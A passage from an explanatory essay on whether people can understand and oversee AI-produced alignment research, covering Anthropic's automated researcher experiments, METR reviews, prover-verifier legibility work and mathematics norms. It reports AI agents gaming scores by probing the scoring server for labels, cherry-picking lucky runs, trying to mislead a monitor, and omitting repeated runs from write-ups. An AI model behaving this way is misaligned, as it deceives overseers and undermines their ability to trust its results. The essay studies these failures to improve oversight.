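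In the main test, the models had to pick which of two chatbot replies people preferred. The score is the share of the performance gap that a training method recovers:

score = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

"Accuracy with correct labels" is the accuracy the same student reaches when trained on the right answers. Suppose the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time and a student trained on correct labels is right 80 per cent of the time. A method that gets the student to 64.6 per cent has recovered 4.6 of the 20 points between them and scores 0.23. A method that gets it to 79.4 per cent scores 0.97.

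The experiment produced those two scores, but the accuracies in the example are invented. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best method scored 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each with its own workspace, reached 0.97 within five days. They worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and posted their findings on a shared forum. The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress.

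The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they had in effect tuned their methods on the test questions. Tests on other data are therefore more informative than the 0.97. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on computer code, about twice the human result. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse. The researchers also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production training system. It raised the result by half a point, which could easily be chance. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the full report calls it only one of the best and gives its original score as 0.78, so the trial is weak evidence about the method that scored 0.97.

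### How the agents gamed the score

The researchers had removed the correct labels from the agents' workspaces, but the agents got some of them from the scoring server. Each test question had two possible answers, so an agent could submit all its predictions, change one and submit them again. The change in score showed which answer was right. The agents did this for the five questions they were least certain about.

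Agents also trained the same model many times with different random settings, kept the luckiest version and used it to train the next generation. This can make a useless method look good. If scores have a standard deviation of one point from run to run, the best of 20 runs will on average be about 1.9 points above the method's true level. On the mathematics questions, an agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the student to ignore the teacher and choose that answer. On the coding questions, agents ran the code to see whether it worked.

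The researchers had predicted none of these tricks. When they closed one loophole, the agents found others. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries, and the tricks were easy to understand once people had seen them. The researchers had been in much the same position as the professional Go players who studied KataGo for years without noticing its weakness.

### What people understood, and "alien science"

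Wen and colleagues say that people could still understand the agents' ideas, and that understanding and checking them took far less time than inventing them would have. The methods support this. The one Anthropic tried in production, for instance, estimates how often the teacher is right on each type of example, then combines the teacher's answer with the strong model's own first guess.

Suppose the teacher prefers reply A and is right 70 per cent of the time on examples like this one, while the strong model gives A only a 20 per cent chance. By Bayes' rule, the probability that A is right is

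(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 0.37

The student therefore trains mostly towards reply B, against its teacher. The method then replaces the first guesses with the trained student's answers and repeats the calculation.

This explanation lets a reader see that the method should fail when the strong model's first guesses are nearly worthless, because they can't then be used to correct the teacher. The researchers believe this is what went wrong in production, and they suggest letting the model reason before it guesses. But they reached this explanation only after the trial, and they had also expected many of the agents' successful directions to fail. They could explain the results afterwards but were not good at predicting them.

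They call a few of the methods "alien", meaning that people would probably not have thought of them. One of these trains the student on only half of the examples, chosen using four criteria, including whether similar examples have the same label. It also prefers examples about which the teacher is moderately unsure, whereas another agent's method starts with those about which the teacher is surest. A person can follow each step of the alien method, but it is less obvious why the combination should work. The method scored 0.75, well above the human result.

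Wen and colleagues use the term "alien science" for research that continues in this direction until people can no longer easily check it. They expect such ideas to appear eventually if developers reward agents only for results. Science would then become "merely hill-climbing", which means raising a score by trying one change after another, and would no longer be about understanding. Anthropic adds that the ideas could become corrupted in ways that people struggle to notice. The April experiment gives only slight evidence for these predictions.

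### Ten alignment failures

In August 2026 Anthropic published a larger experiment. Its agents, now running on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, flattery and inventing facts. Earlier work had produced benchmarks for each. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, scored a method by how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score it closed on each of three to five benchmarks. They combined these results with a geometric mean so that an agent could not ignore any one benchmark. A method that closes 80 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and 10 per cent on a third scores 0.40, compared with 0.57 for the ordinary average.

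For each method, the overseers received the trained model, the code that produced it, a description of the training data and a "mini-paper". The agent had to write the mini-paper before training the model, so that it could not invent a justification for a result it had already seen. The mini-paper explained the idea, why the agent expected it to work, the related research and the training procedure. An AI monitor compared the mini-paper with the code and rejected the method if they differed in any important way.

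The mini-paper on deception shows what people could learn from this. Some models answer a question correctly, then contradict themselves when a user pressures them or mentions a false "fact". The best agent's method trained the model on pairs of prompts that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one. The model had to accept the true statement and correct the false one, so it could not succeed by disagreeing with everything. The best human proposal for deception used the same basic idea, that pressure should not change the model's answer. A reader can also infer that this training should do little for a model that never knew the fact.

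Most of the methods stayed close to published work, which may be why people could still follow them. For example, 98 per cent of the methods for reducing flattery trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, a known technique. In two extra runs, the researchers had an AI judge reject any method that was not novel enough. The winning methods from these runs scored far higher for novelty than the winner from the ordinary runs, and higher than the human ideas. In a separate test of behaviour, one did much better than the ordinary winner and the other did worse. Developers can therefore push agents towards less familiar ideas, and may be tempted to if those ideas sometimes work better.

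The agents produced 1,601 methods. Reading every mini-paper at 15 minutes each would take one person ten working weeks, and the researchers used AI systems to sort the methods by type, complexity and novelty. People could study any method they chose, but their understanding of the whole collection depended partly on AI systems like those that produced it.

### How people checked the results

Chen and colleagues tested the best methods on benchmarks that the agents had never seen, on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. For each of the ten failures, the top method did better than the untrained model on the unseen benchmark. When agents optimised a single benchmark instead of several, the improvement did not carry over. Much of the human judgement therefore went into choosing the benchmarks. People read about 25 examples and 25 model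 responses before accepting each benchmark.

The agents' lead over human researchers is smaller than it first appears. Anthropic's chart for deception shows the agents closing 85 per cent of the gap and people closing 20 per cent. But the figure for people is the average of six researchers' proposals, while the agents could pick the best of more than 150 attempts. The best agent method was only 20 per cent better than the best human one. The 28 researchers also could not test and improve their ideas, and Chen and colleagues do not regard this as a direct comparison.

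The researchers also compared 30 runs that started from ideas written by people with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two sets did about equally well, so on problems like these, people's main contribution may soon be to decide what to measure and whether to believe the result.

In its summary, Anthropic says that the methods worked "without degrading capabilities". But an appendix to the full report shows that the models' ability to follow instructions fell in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The methods passed because the test was too small to distinguish drops of that size from chance. If rises and falls were equally likely, ten independent cases would all be falls about once in 1,000 times. The cases are not fully independent, because they involved only five untrained models, but chance is still an unlikely explanation for the pattern. Chen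 and colleagues report all of this and say that the test can only rule out a collapse, but an overseer who read only the summary would not know it.

The researchers also checked for cheating and flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods. In 26 of these, the agent had retrained the same model in the hope of a better score. Others copied the format of a benchmark or tried to mislead the monitor. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its alignment failure, and none became a method that the researchers reported. But the monitor was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have shared some of the agents' blind spots. It relied partly on the agents' written reasoning, and models are increasingly able to solve hard problems without writing their reasoning down.

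Two of the researchers worked on both experiments, and the August design shows what they had learned from the first. The agents now submitted trained models instead of answers, so they could no longer find the correct labels by changing one prediction at a time. The researchers also kept the unseen benchmarks where the agents could not read them. This is the clearest case so far of overseers becoming better judges by studying AI research. However, they learned by investigating exactly how the agents had cheated, not from the methods that scored well, and they still depended on AI monitors to apply the lesson to 1,601 methods.

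### Research without a reliable score

Both Anthropic experiments used problems that a computer could score. Much alignment research can't be scored this way, and Bowkis and colleagues expect undetected mistakes to be most dangerous in that work. Two other studies of research that is harder to measure suggest what overseers might receive.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of computing each and asked them to invent a new way to train models. The researchers compared the results with a recent human invention that neither system had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how much it slowed training. Fable 5 achieved no improvement.

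The write-ups made the work look better than it was. Both systems had repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score, and their reasoning shows that they knew this would inflate their results. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not mention them at all. Both also explained their methods in detail, although the mechanisms they described did very little and came largely from existing work. Almost nothing in the write-ups was false, but a reader would have learned the wrong reason for the gains. The researchers had to check every result themselves, which they could do because they knew how large the human method's gain was. Overseers of truly new research would have no such figure.

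Newer systems whose training data probably included the human method did better but did not match it. GPT-6 Astra, the most successful, partly rebuilt the human method without mentioning it.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two research papers that were not yet public. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of access to Claude Opus 4.8 and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would for a conference. On a scale of 1 to 6, they gave one a 2 and the other a 1, and rejected both.

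The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, without human help, and Kirgis and colleagues found no hidden or misreported results. But the agents gave up their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests and then presented the failures as findings. The reviewers could hardly follow the papers, even after the researchers asked the agents to rewrite them more clearly. One called the writing "dense and heavily hedged", and the other could not quickly tell what was important.

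AI reviewers had found many of the same faults as the human reviewers. The agents repeatedly sent drafts to the AI reviewers, received mostly rejections, and responded by adding caveats. The AI reviews gave equal weight to the worst problems and many minor ones, whereas the human reviewers knew which were fatal. This suggests that AI systems could list possible flaws and people could decide which matter. But both papers were bad, so the study doesn't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

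The human reviewers had spent months on the same questions, so they were about as well prepared as judges can be. Overseers who leave research to AI systems will lack this preparation. But the reviewers were also less neutral, because they knew that an AI system had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also asked 12 of their collaborators, who study AI for a living, to predict what the agents would achieve. Most wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors, and the median estimate of a paper's chance of acceptance was 30 per cent.

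Two papers and one training problem are a small sample, and companies have since released stronger models. The agents' research will probably improve, but it may not become easier to judge, because better agents may make fewer of the obvious mistakes that made the problems in these papers easy to see.

### How confidently experts can judge a current system

To decide whether its AI systems are safe enough to use, a company has to combine many results like these into one conclusion. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) does this for the company's own models. It claims that severe hidden misalignment is "very unlikely", based on four arguments drawn from earlier models, from deliberately bad training, from the way the company trained the new models and from tests of their behaviour. Each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify the stronger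 conclusion only if they don't all fail for the same reason. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk. Their reason for reassurance will weaken as models become more capable, which is when overseers will most need to know whether automated alignment research has worked.

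The three reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal report, and they describe their review as fairly lightweight. More access helps but does not remove the uncertainty. Anthropic also shared extensive private data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

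AI-risk researcher Ajeya Cotra thinks nobody yet has a settled method for such judgements. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra points out that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. The problem is greater in the August experiment, because its agents raised benchmark scores on purpose. Testing on unseen benchmarks gives some protection, but an overseer still has to decide whether those benchmarks resemble the situations that matter.

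### An experiment on the overseers

Neither these studies nor the experiments on learning measured whether people become better judges of later AI research. Anthropic's mini-papers would be good for comparing overseers who work out why AI results hold with overseers who only use them. Each mini-paper describes a method before anyone knows how well it works, and the researchers can later measure its performance on an unseen benchmark. They could ask both groups to predict that result from the mini-paper and compare how accurate they were.

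Suppose 60 alignment researchers were randomly assigned to three groups of 20. Everybody would first read 80 mini-papers and judge which methods would work, 40 with AI help and 40 without. Half of the methods should be ones that work, and a few should contain planted flaws, such as benchmark questions hidden in the training data. One group would then study earlier AI-produced methods for 20 hours, another would only use them, and the third would do unrelated work. Finally, everybody would judge 80 new methods from a stronger AI system in the same way.

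The new methods would have to address different alignment failures. Otherwise people could do well just by remembering which techniques had scored highly before. The researchers would compare each group's improvement with that of the group that did unrelated work:

| Unaided judgement | Aided judgement | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Improves | Improves | People learned something general about judging AI research |
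| Stays the same or declines | Improves | People judge better only while they have the help |
| Improves | Stays the same | People learned what the AI help could already tell them |
| Stays the same or declines | Stays the same or declines | The earlier results did not prepare people for later ones |

If the group that studied the methods improved without help and the group that only used them did not, that would be strong evidence that overseers need to understand AI-produced research. If both groups improved equally, working results might be enough for this kind of judgement.

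Groups of 20 would be enough to detect a ten-percentage-point difference in unaided accuracy about four times out of five, if people's scores differed mostly by chance. Each person would work for about 60 hours, at 15 minutes a mini-paper. Anthropic paid its human researchers $150 an hour, so the total would be roughly $540,000. That is 30 times the cost of the April agents' work, but a large AI company could easily afford it.

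METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) shows that researchers can run a randomised study of this general type. METR gave people eight hours to make a training program run faster and randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight. The pilot measured how fast the program ran, not whether people could judge the AI system's work.

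The proposed experiment would be much harder to run for safety arguments, because nobody can yet check an argument about a system that does not exist. Researchers could use arguments about older models that later evidence has settled, such as a claim that a model would not cheat on a certain kind of test. The participants and any AI system helping them would have to be unaware of the outcome.

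## Ways to keep people able to understand AI-produced research

Companies, universities and journals have to decide now how to use AI-produced results, before anyone has run such an experiment. People have proposed many ways to help humans keep up with the results, but researchers have tested only a few, mostly in small experiments. The case for the others rests largely on argument.

### Recording what people cannot explain

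The easiest proposal to carry out is to record what people understand. Heidari and Mohseni want authors who report an AI-found result to state whether any human can explain why it holds, and authors who rely on an unexplained result to say so. With these statements, a mathematician who wanted to use OpenAI's October theorem about equations in fractions could see how much of it still rested on unexplained work. Funders would pay people to explain results, starting with those that would do the most damage if wrong and those that many other results depend on.

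The labels are easy to apply, but they depend on researchers judging their own understanding, which people do badly. Heidari and Mohseni reply that a reviewer can expose a false label by questioning the authors, whereas nobody can check claims like "we formed our own interpretation before asking the AI system". Two labels are also too few for a result like the Riemann proof, which people can explain only in part. A more useful label would list the parts that people can explain and name someone who can explain each.

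Heidari and Mohseni also propose a two-part test for deciding which tasks to hand to an AI system. First, the scientific community must still be able to understand, defend and contest the resulting claims independently, and must keep the skills to do so. Second, accountable people must still decide which questions matter and what the findings mean. By this test, mathematicians can let an AI system formalise a proof they wrote themselves, but ethnographers cannot let one conduct their interviews, because their relationship with the participants is the method.

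The test is harder to apply to a gradual loss of skill. A team could hand over its coding one year and its error analysis the next, and each step could look harmless because other teams still had the skill. If every team reasons this way, the community loses the skill. Heidari and Mohseni would look for such losses in examinations, job talks and replies to reviewers, where people already have to answer for their work. AI companies are outside most of these institutions, and Heidari and Mohseni accept that scientific norms do not bind the companies in the same way.

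Heidari and Mohseni set four conditions for putting speed before understanding: exceptional stakes, a democratic decision, public disclosure and priority for later explanation. These would suit a government in an epidemic, but an AI company racing a competitor would find it hard to arrange a democratic decision and would be tempted to treat every release as exceptional.

### Rewarding people who explain results

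Tao wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first to prove something and more for writing results up, refereeing them and working them into textbooks. His rule of thumb is that authors should publish a result only if they can show that they could give a clear, expert-level talk on it, with correct attribution.

In *The fall of the theorem economy* (April 2026), the mathematician David Bessis described what can happen without such rewards. Maryna Viazovska won a Fields Medal for finding the densest way to pack spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. Volunteers were partway through a project of several years to write her proofs in Lean when a startup, Math Inc, drew on their work and finished it with AI. Its version is about 200,000 lines long and lacks clear definitions and parts that other mathematicians could reuse. Somebody could tidy it up, but Bessis sees "no social reward left" for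 doing so because Math Inc already has the credit for being first.

He expects formal mathematics to split into two layers. One is Mathlib, Lean's main library, which people curate so that others can read and reuse it. The other is a growing stock of correct proofs that no human has understood, which he calls "Mathslop". *A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* (2026) proposes that AI agents maintain such libraries, but acknowledges that the libraries will grow faster than anyone can read them. It predicts that papers, summaries and discussions written for people will matter more than verification.

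Bessis thinks it would be rational to spend $10 billion of computing on the equations of fusion plasma if that led to power stations sooner, even if an explanation took another century or two. He would not say this about the Riemann hypothesis, because he thinks understanding is the main reason to want a proof. Safety arguments are like the Riemann hypothesis in this respect, since overseers need the reasons as well as the conclusion.

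People can also produce results too quickly for their field. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, recalls that Thurston proved theorems in his first subject, the theory of foliations, so fast that other mathematicians left it within a couple of years. Many interesting questions remained, but colleagues advised one another to stay away. The unit distance proof and the Jacobian counterexample instead drew people in, probably because those who explained them could also win credit for new results. Rewards for explanation may therefore matter most for results that are neither famous nor easy to extend.

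Tao's rule would be a strong test if the audience could ask questions, since anybody can rehearse a talk that an AI system wrote. A journal that followed the rule could not yet publish the Riemann proof, because even Alpöge can explain it only in part. That delay seems right for a journal, whose readers want to follow the argument. Withholding the Lean files as well would be wrong, because other mathematicians could rely on the theorem as soon as the check was finished. A public archive could accept the files, with a label, while the journal waited.

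Polish can hide where the difficulty lies, so better writing does not always help readers. Tao encourages authors to describe their false starts, but AI systems seldom reveal how they solved a problem. A developer could have a system report which steps took it the most attempts, though these may not be the steps a person finds hard. Readers can also learn what to expect from AI proofs. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) found that AI systems tend to rebuild an argument from basic facts where a mathematician would cite a known shortcut. A reader who knows this can look for the shortcut.

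The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) is the closest thing mathematicians have to a common policy. Sixteen mathematicians and scholars from related fields wrote it after a workshop in Leiden and published it on 2 June. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it. It recommends that mathematicians disclose the AI tools they use and take full responsibility for whatever they publish. Its other recommendations include that professional societies insist on peer review and that funders support public laboratories independent of industry. The recommendation closest to Tao's rule is only that societies setting standards for machine-found results "might" require a human description of the central argument.

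The declaration is voluntary, and a company can follow much of it while giving people little help in understanding its results. In August OpenAI published solutions to ten long-open problems, with manuscripts and Lean proofs, and did not claim human authorship. Collas objects that the manuscripts name nobody a reader could ask why a proof goes the way it does. Collas would ask any company that announces a result whether the whole argument is public, who chose the problem and its wording and when, how outsiders have checked the result, and who will answer questions about it. Answering readers' questions requires the company to employ or pay somebody who understands the result, not just publish more text.

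### Training AI systems to be easier to check

Developers could instead train AI systems to produce work that people can follow. People's time is scarce, so one method uses a weaker AI system as a stand-in for a person. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI on school mathematics problems whose answers they knew. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions. A much smaller model, the verifier, estimated how likely each solution was to be correct. If *v*(*x*, *z*) is the verifier's score for solution *z* to problem *x*, the ideal pair would meet two conditions:

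- **Completeness:** the prover always gives a correct solution, and *v*(*x*, *z*) = 1 for each one.
- **Soundness:** *v*(*x*, *z*) = 0 for every wrong solution, even from a prover of the same kind that is trying to fool the verifier.

Real models can only approach these conditions. The researchers told the prover to play one of two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earned rewards for wrong solutions that convinced it. The researchers then trained a new verifier on solutions from both roles and began another round.

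For comparison, they trained a prover only to get the right answer. It solved the most problems, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became mostly unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. With the helpful prover from the game, people improved from round to round. By the end, they judged its solutions as well as those of the original model, which had learned partly from human-written mathematics. The helpful prover also solved many more problems than the original model, but it got only about 60 per cent right, compared with 80 per cent for the prover trained only on correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax".

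A person with 45 seconds can find a mistake in a calculation but cannot absorb a new idea. The experiment by Kirchner and colleagues measured whether people could tell right solutions from wrong ones, which the paper distinguishes from explaining how a model reasoned. Overseers could therefore become much better at checking an AI system's work without learning why its methods succeed.

The size of the verifier mattered too. In the main experiment it was about a thousandth of the prover's size, measured by training compute. When it was ten times smaller, training became unstable and the solutions were poor and hard to read. A verifier as large as the prover stopped getting harder to fool. Better tuning might have solved either problem, but Kirchner and colleagues suspect there are real limits on the size gap. If so, people might eventually be too far behind AI systems for a method like this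 to help them.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried to avoid the legibility tax by dividing the work between two models. A solver learns only to get the right answer. A translator then rewrites each solution so that a small verifier can check it, without changing the answer. On 1,024 test problems, the solver got 57.0 per cent right and the translated solutions 56.9 per cent. A prover trained much as in the 2024 experiment got 22.3 per cent. The experiment shows, for small models, that translation need not reduce accuracy. No people judged the translations, so it does not show that they help human readers.

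A translator that always keeps the solver's answer must also write up the solver's wrong answers, which were 43 per cent of the total in this experiment. Kim and Lee penalised the translator for making wrong answers especially convincing, but they could do this only because they knew the right ones. With a new result, nobody would know when to apply the penalty. A translated proof is still a good proof if every step is valid, however the solver found the answer, but outside mathematics, a clear account of something like why a training method works may be false.

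Training can also make a system more persuasive without making its work better. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), researchers trained models to win human approval. People then misjudged the models' programs 45.7 per cent of the time, up from 31.3 per cent, although the models had become no better at the task. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which deliberately misleading explanations persuaded people more than accurate ones. The mistakes of the sneaky prover, a model trained to write convincing but wrong solutions, also grew subtler, and people caught fewer of them, although the researchers warn that the study of this had design flaws. Overseers could still use errors planted by such a model for practice.

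Giving readers something they can test may help more. In *Explorable Proofs* (2026), researchers used AI to link a written proof to a Lean version that can run on examples. A reader puzzled by a step can choose numbers and see what happens to them at that step. People with this tool answered questions about the proofs more correctly and in more detail. The Lean version may still not match the text, as when ChatGPT repaired a false proof without saying so.

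### A version that a person can follow

Yu and Jia (2025), in *Truth Without Comprehension*, proposed a general rule that every proof should have a version short enough for its reader. Each reader *a*, who may be a person or a machine, sets a budget β(*a*) of time or computing and a tolerance δ(*a*) for how far the short version may depart in meaning from the original. For every proof *P* there must then be a version *P*′ that the reader accepts, with

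cost(*P*′) ≤ β(*a*) and *D*(*P*, *P*′) ≤ δ(*a*)

where *D* measures the difference in meaning.

The proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, shows why readers would need an outline of a long formal proof. The ordinary version fills a few hundred pages, but the formal version has hundreds of millions of basic steps. At Yu and Jia's reading speed of 1,000 steps an hour, 300 million steps would take 150 years of full-time work. A mathematician with 100 hours to spare would read an outline and let the computer check the steps.

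The formula is exact, but nobody knows how to calculate *D*, and Yu and Jia acknowledge that fields and individuals would disagree about how much lost meaning is acceptable. They suggest replacing the deeper parts of a proof with cryptographic hashes, short codes that let a computer confirm that nobody has altered the missing part. A hash doesn't show the reader why that part is true, so the proposal could produce something like Rubinstein's guide, a text of manageable length with gaps that only the computer can fill.

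Yu and Jia also admit that some proofs may have no version that is both short and faithful enough. Mathematics would then divide into a part humans can understand and a part they cannot. Even where a good short version exists, AI systems may struggle to write it. *An Alternative Approach to Formal Mathematics that Focuses on Communication and Accessibility* (2026) explains that turning formal code into English is relatively easy, but the result is as hard to learn from as the code. Explaining a proof well requires knowing the surrounding mathematics and the intended reader, so it will probably be much harder to automate than formal proof has been.

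### Learning from the model itself

People could study the AI system as well as its output. Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, has suggested using a trained model as a microscope. Developers would train a network to predict something, such as which molecules kill bacteria, but would not let it act in the world. Researchers would work out what the network had learned and use that knowledge themselves. They could test each idea in the ordinary way, so it would matter much less whether the network was trustworthy.

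The attempt to teach AlphaZero's ideas to chess grandmasters was close to a trial of the microscope approach, and it shows how laborious such work can be. The approach would also be slower than letting a capable system act, so a company racing its competitors would be reluctant to rely on it. Researchers might find only ideas similar to ones they already have and wrongly believe they had seen everything important.

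AI models could do some of the teaching themselves. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) argues that language models with a "teaching mode" could help people keep up with ideas that may be superhuman. The proposal's value depends on how well models teach, which developers would need to measure separately from how well they solve problems. It also depends on the models being honest. Chemists can check a model's explanation of a reaction in the laboratory, but overseers who ask a model to explain its own motives are relying on the same model they are trying to judge.

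### Keeping skills in use

All these explanations most help people who know enough to question them, and people need practice to keep that knowledge. Heidari and Mohseni would have new researchers work without AI on the parts of research that build skill until senior colleagues judge them competent, and let them delegate more after that. Because universities cannot police what students do in private, Heidari and Mohseni would have them test the skills directly, by asking students to defend their methods aloud, carry out an analysis in front of examiners and criticise a paper they had not seen before.

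Tao also wants tight limits on AI in the training of young mathematicians. In *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Commelin, Jamnik and colleagues (2026) propose that universities spend more time teaching students to pose problems, communicate ideas and find faults in arguments. At the Leiden workshop, which they organised, people disagreed about which work students can safely skip. Some were glad to give tedious proof-writing to computers, while others thought this work might include an essential part of the craft. Shen and Tamkin's experiment gives the second group some support, since the programmers who had to fix their own errors learned more.

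Experienced people may need practice too, as the study of Polish endoscopists suggests. Professional Go players get it in tournaments, where they must play without AI. Overseers could similarly spend one day in ten reviewing AI work unaided. They should use old cases whose answers the organisers know, so that mistakes do no harm and reviewers find out how they did. Nobody has measured whether one day in ten is enough.

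People will find these habits hard to keep if their rivals get ahead without them. Heidari and Mohseni therefore want universities to reward mentoring in hiring and promotion, and to judge it by what trainees go on to do. Joint papers are a poor measure because AI makes them easy to produce.

### A worked example

Comprehension tests could show whether any of these measures are working. All the numbers in the following example are invented.

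Suppose a company's AI assistant reports that it has finished a task when it has not in 20 per cent of test cases. An AI agent devises a new training method, and the figure falls to 2 per cent. Six overseers have to decide how far to rely on the method.

To find out whether the improvement is real, a separate group first writes 1,000 test tasks that the agent has never seen. The old model makes false reports on 200 of them and the new one on 20. Allowing for chance, the new model's true rate is probably between 1.2 and 3.1 per cent. The group also confirms that the model's other abilities have not dropped. These results verify the method for tasks of this kind.

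According to the agent's write-up, the model learned to check its activity log before reporting because it was trained on pairs of tasks that were identical except that a tool silently failed in one of them. But the model may only have learned to avoid the confident phrases that the automatic grader looks for. Hiding the log can separate the two explanations. If the model relies on the log, the false reports should return. If it has only learned to sound cautious, hiding the log should change little, and the model should often fail to say that it has finished a task when it has.

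Each overseer studies the method for 20 hours and then takes four tests without AI help:

| Test | What the overseer does | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Explain | Explains the method to a sceptical colleague and predicts the result of an experiment that could prove the explanation wrong | The experiment comes out as predicted |
| Predict | Says in which of 20 new situations the method will keep false reports below 5 per cent | 15 right |
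| Extend | Adapts the method to another fault, such as misquoting documents | The adapted method beats an unchanged copy |
| Find planted errors | Reviews 20 versions of the code and write-up, ten of which contain an error | Finds eight errors, with at most two false alarms |

For the prediction test, the separate group first tries the method in many situations and picks ten in which it works and ten in which it does not. Passing takes 15 or more correct predictions. Someone who guesses would pass about 2 per cent of the time, and someone who is right in 80 per cent of such cases would pass about four times in five. If six people guess, there is a 12 per cent chance that at least one passes, so the team requires two people to pass, which would happen by luck less than 1 per cent of the time. For the planted errors, a reviewer who normally finds half of them would find at least eight only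 about one time in 20.

A pass shows that at least two people have a good chance of noticing where the method will stop working and repairing it when it does, but not that the method is safe. The team also repeats the planted-error test on new material with AI help, to measure how well people judge with that help.

If the study and tests take 60 hours per person, a team of six spends 360 hours, or $54,000 at $150 an hour. That is reasonable for a method that the company will use widely. But if its agents produced 100 such methods a month, the study and tests would take about 225 people working full time, so the team would have to reserve this work for the methods it meant to rely on most.

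Now suppose that the method still works but nobody passes. The prediction scores range from 8 to 13. When the separate group hides the log, false reports stay at 2 per cent, so the agent's explanation is wrong, and none of the overseers can offer a better one. Most of them find eight planted errors with AI help and about four without it.

The team should keep using the new method for some work. If the assistant writes 10,000 reports a day, the new method cuts the false ones from 2,000 to 200. The team can use it where somebody can catch and undo a mistake, such as in routine programming, and record the method as verified but not understood. People then check 200 random reports a day, expecting about four to be false, and switch back to the old model if they find ten or more. If the rate of false reports stayed at 2 per cent, that would happen by chance on fewer than one day in 100. If the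 rate rose to 10 per cent, they would almost certainly find out on the first day.

These checks detect only failures that people can recognise, and only after they have happened. The team should therefore not use the method where a single false report could do irreversible harm, such as when reporting whether a safety test ran. It also should not treat the 2 per cent as evidence that a stronger model trained in the same way would be honest. The overseers should rely on their AI-assisted reviews only as far as the planted-error results justify, and should preferably use an assistant from a different developer.

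Meanwhile, some of the overseers can take the method apart, as the physicists did with their detector designs. Suppose they remove most of its components and find a simpler method that leaves 4 per cent false reports, and three of the overseers now pass every test. The simpler method would produce 200 more false reports a day, but the company would know when it will fail. The company could reasonably keep the version that nobody understands for routine programming. For reports on safety tests, it should choose the simpler one and have people check every report.

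If months pass and nobody can explain or simplify the method, the restrictions should stay. The team should write down the pass marks and the restrictions before anyone takes the tests, because people will be most tempted to relax them when a method works well and nobody knows why.
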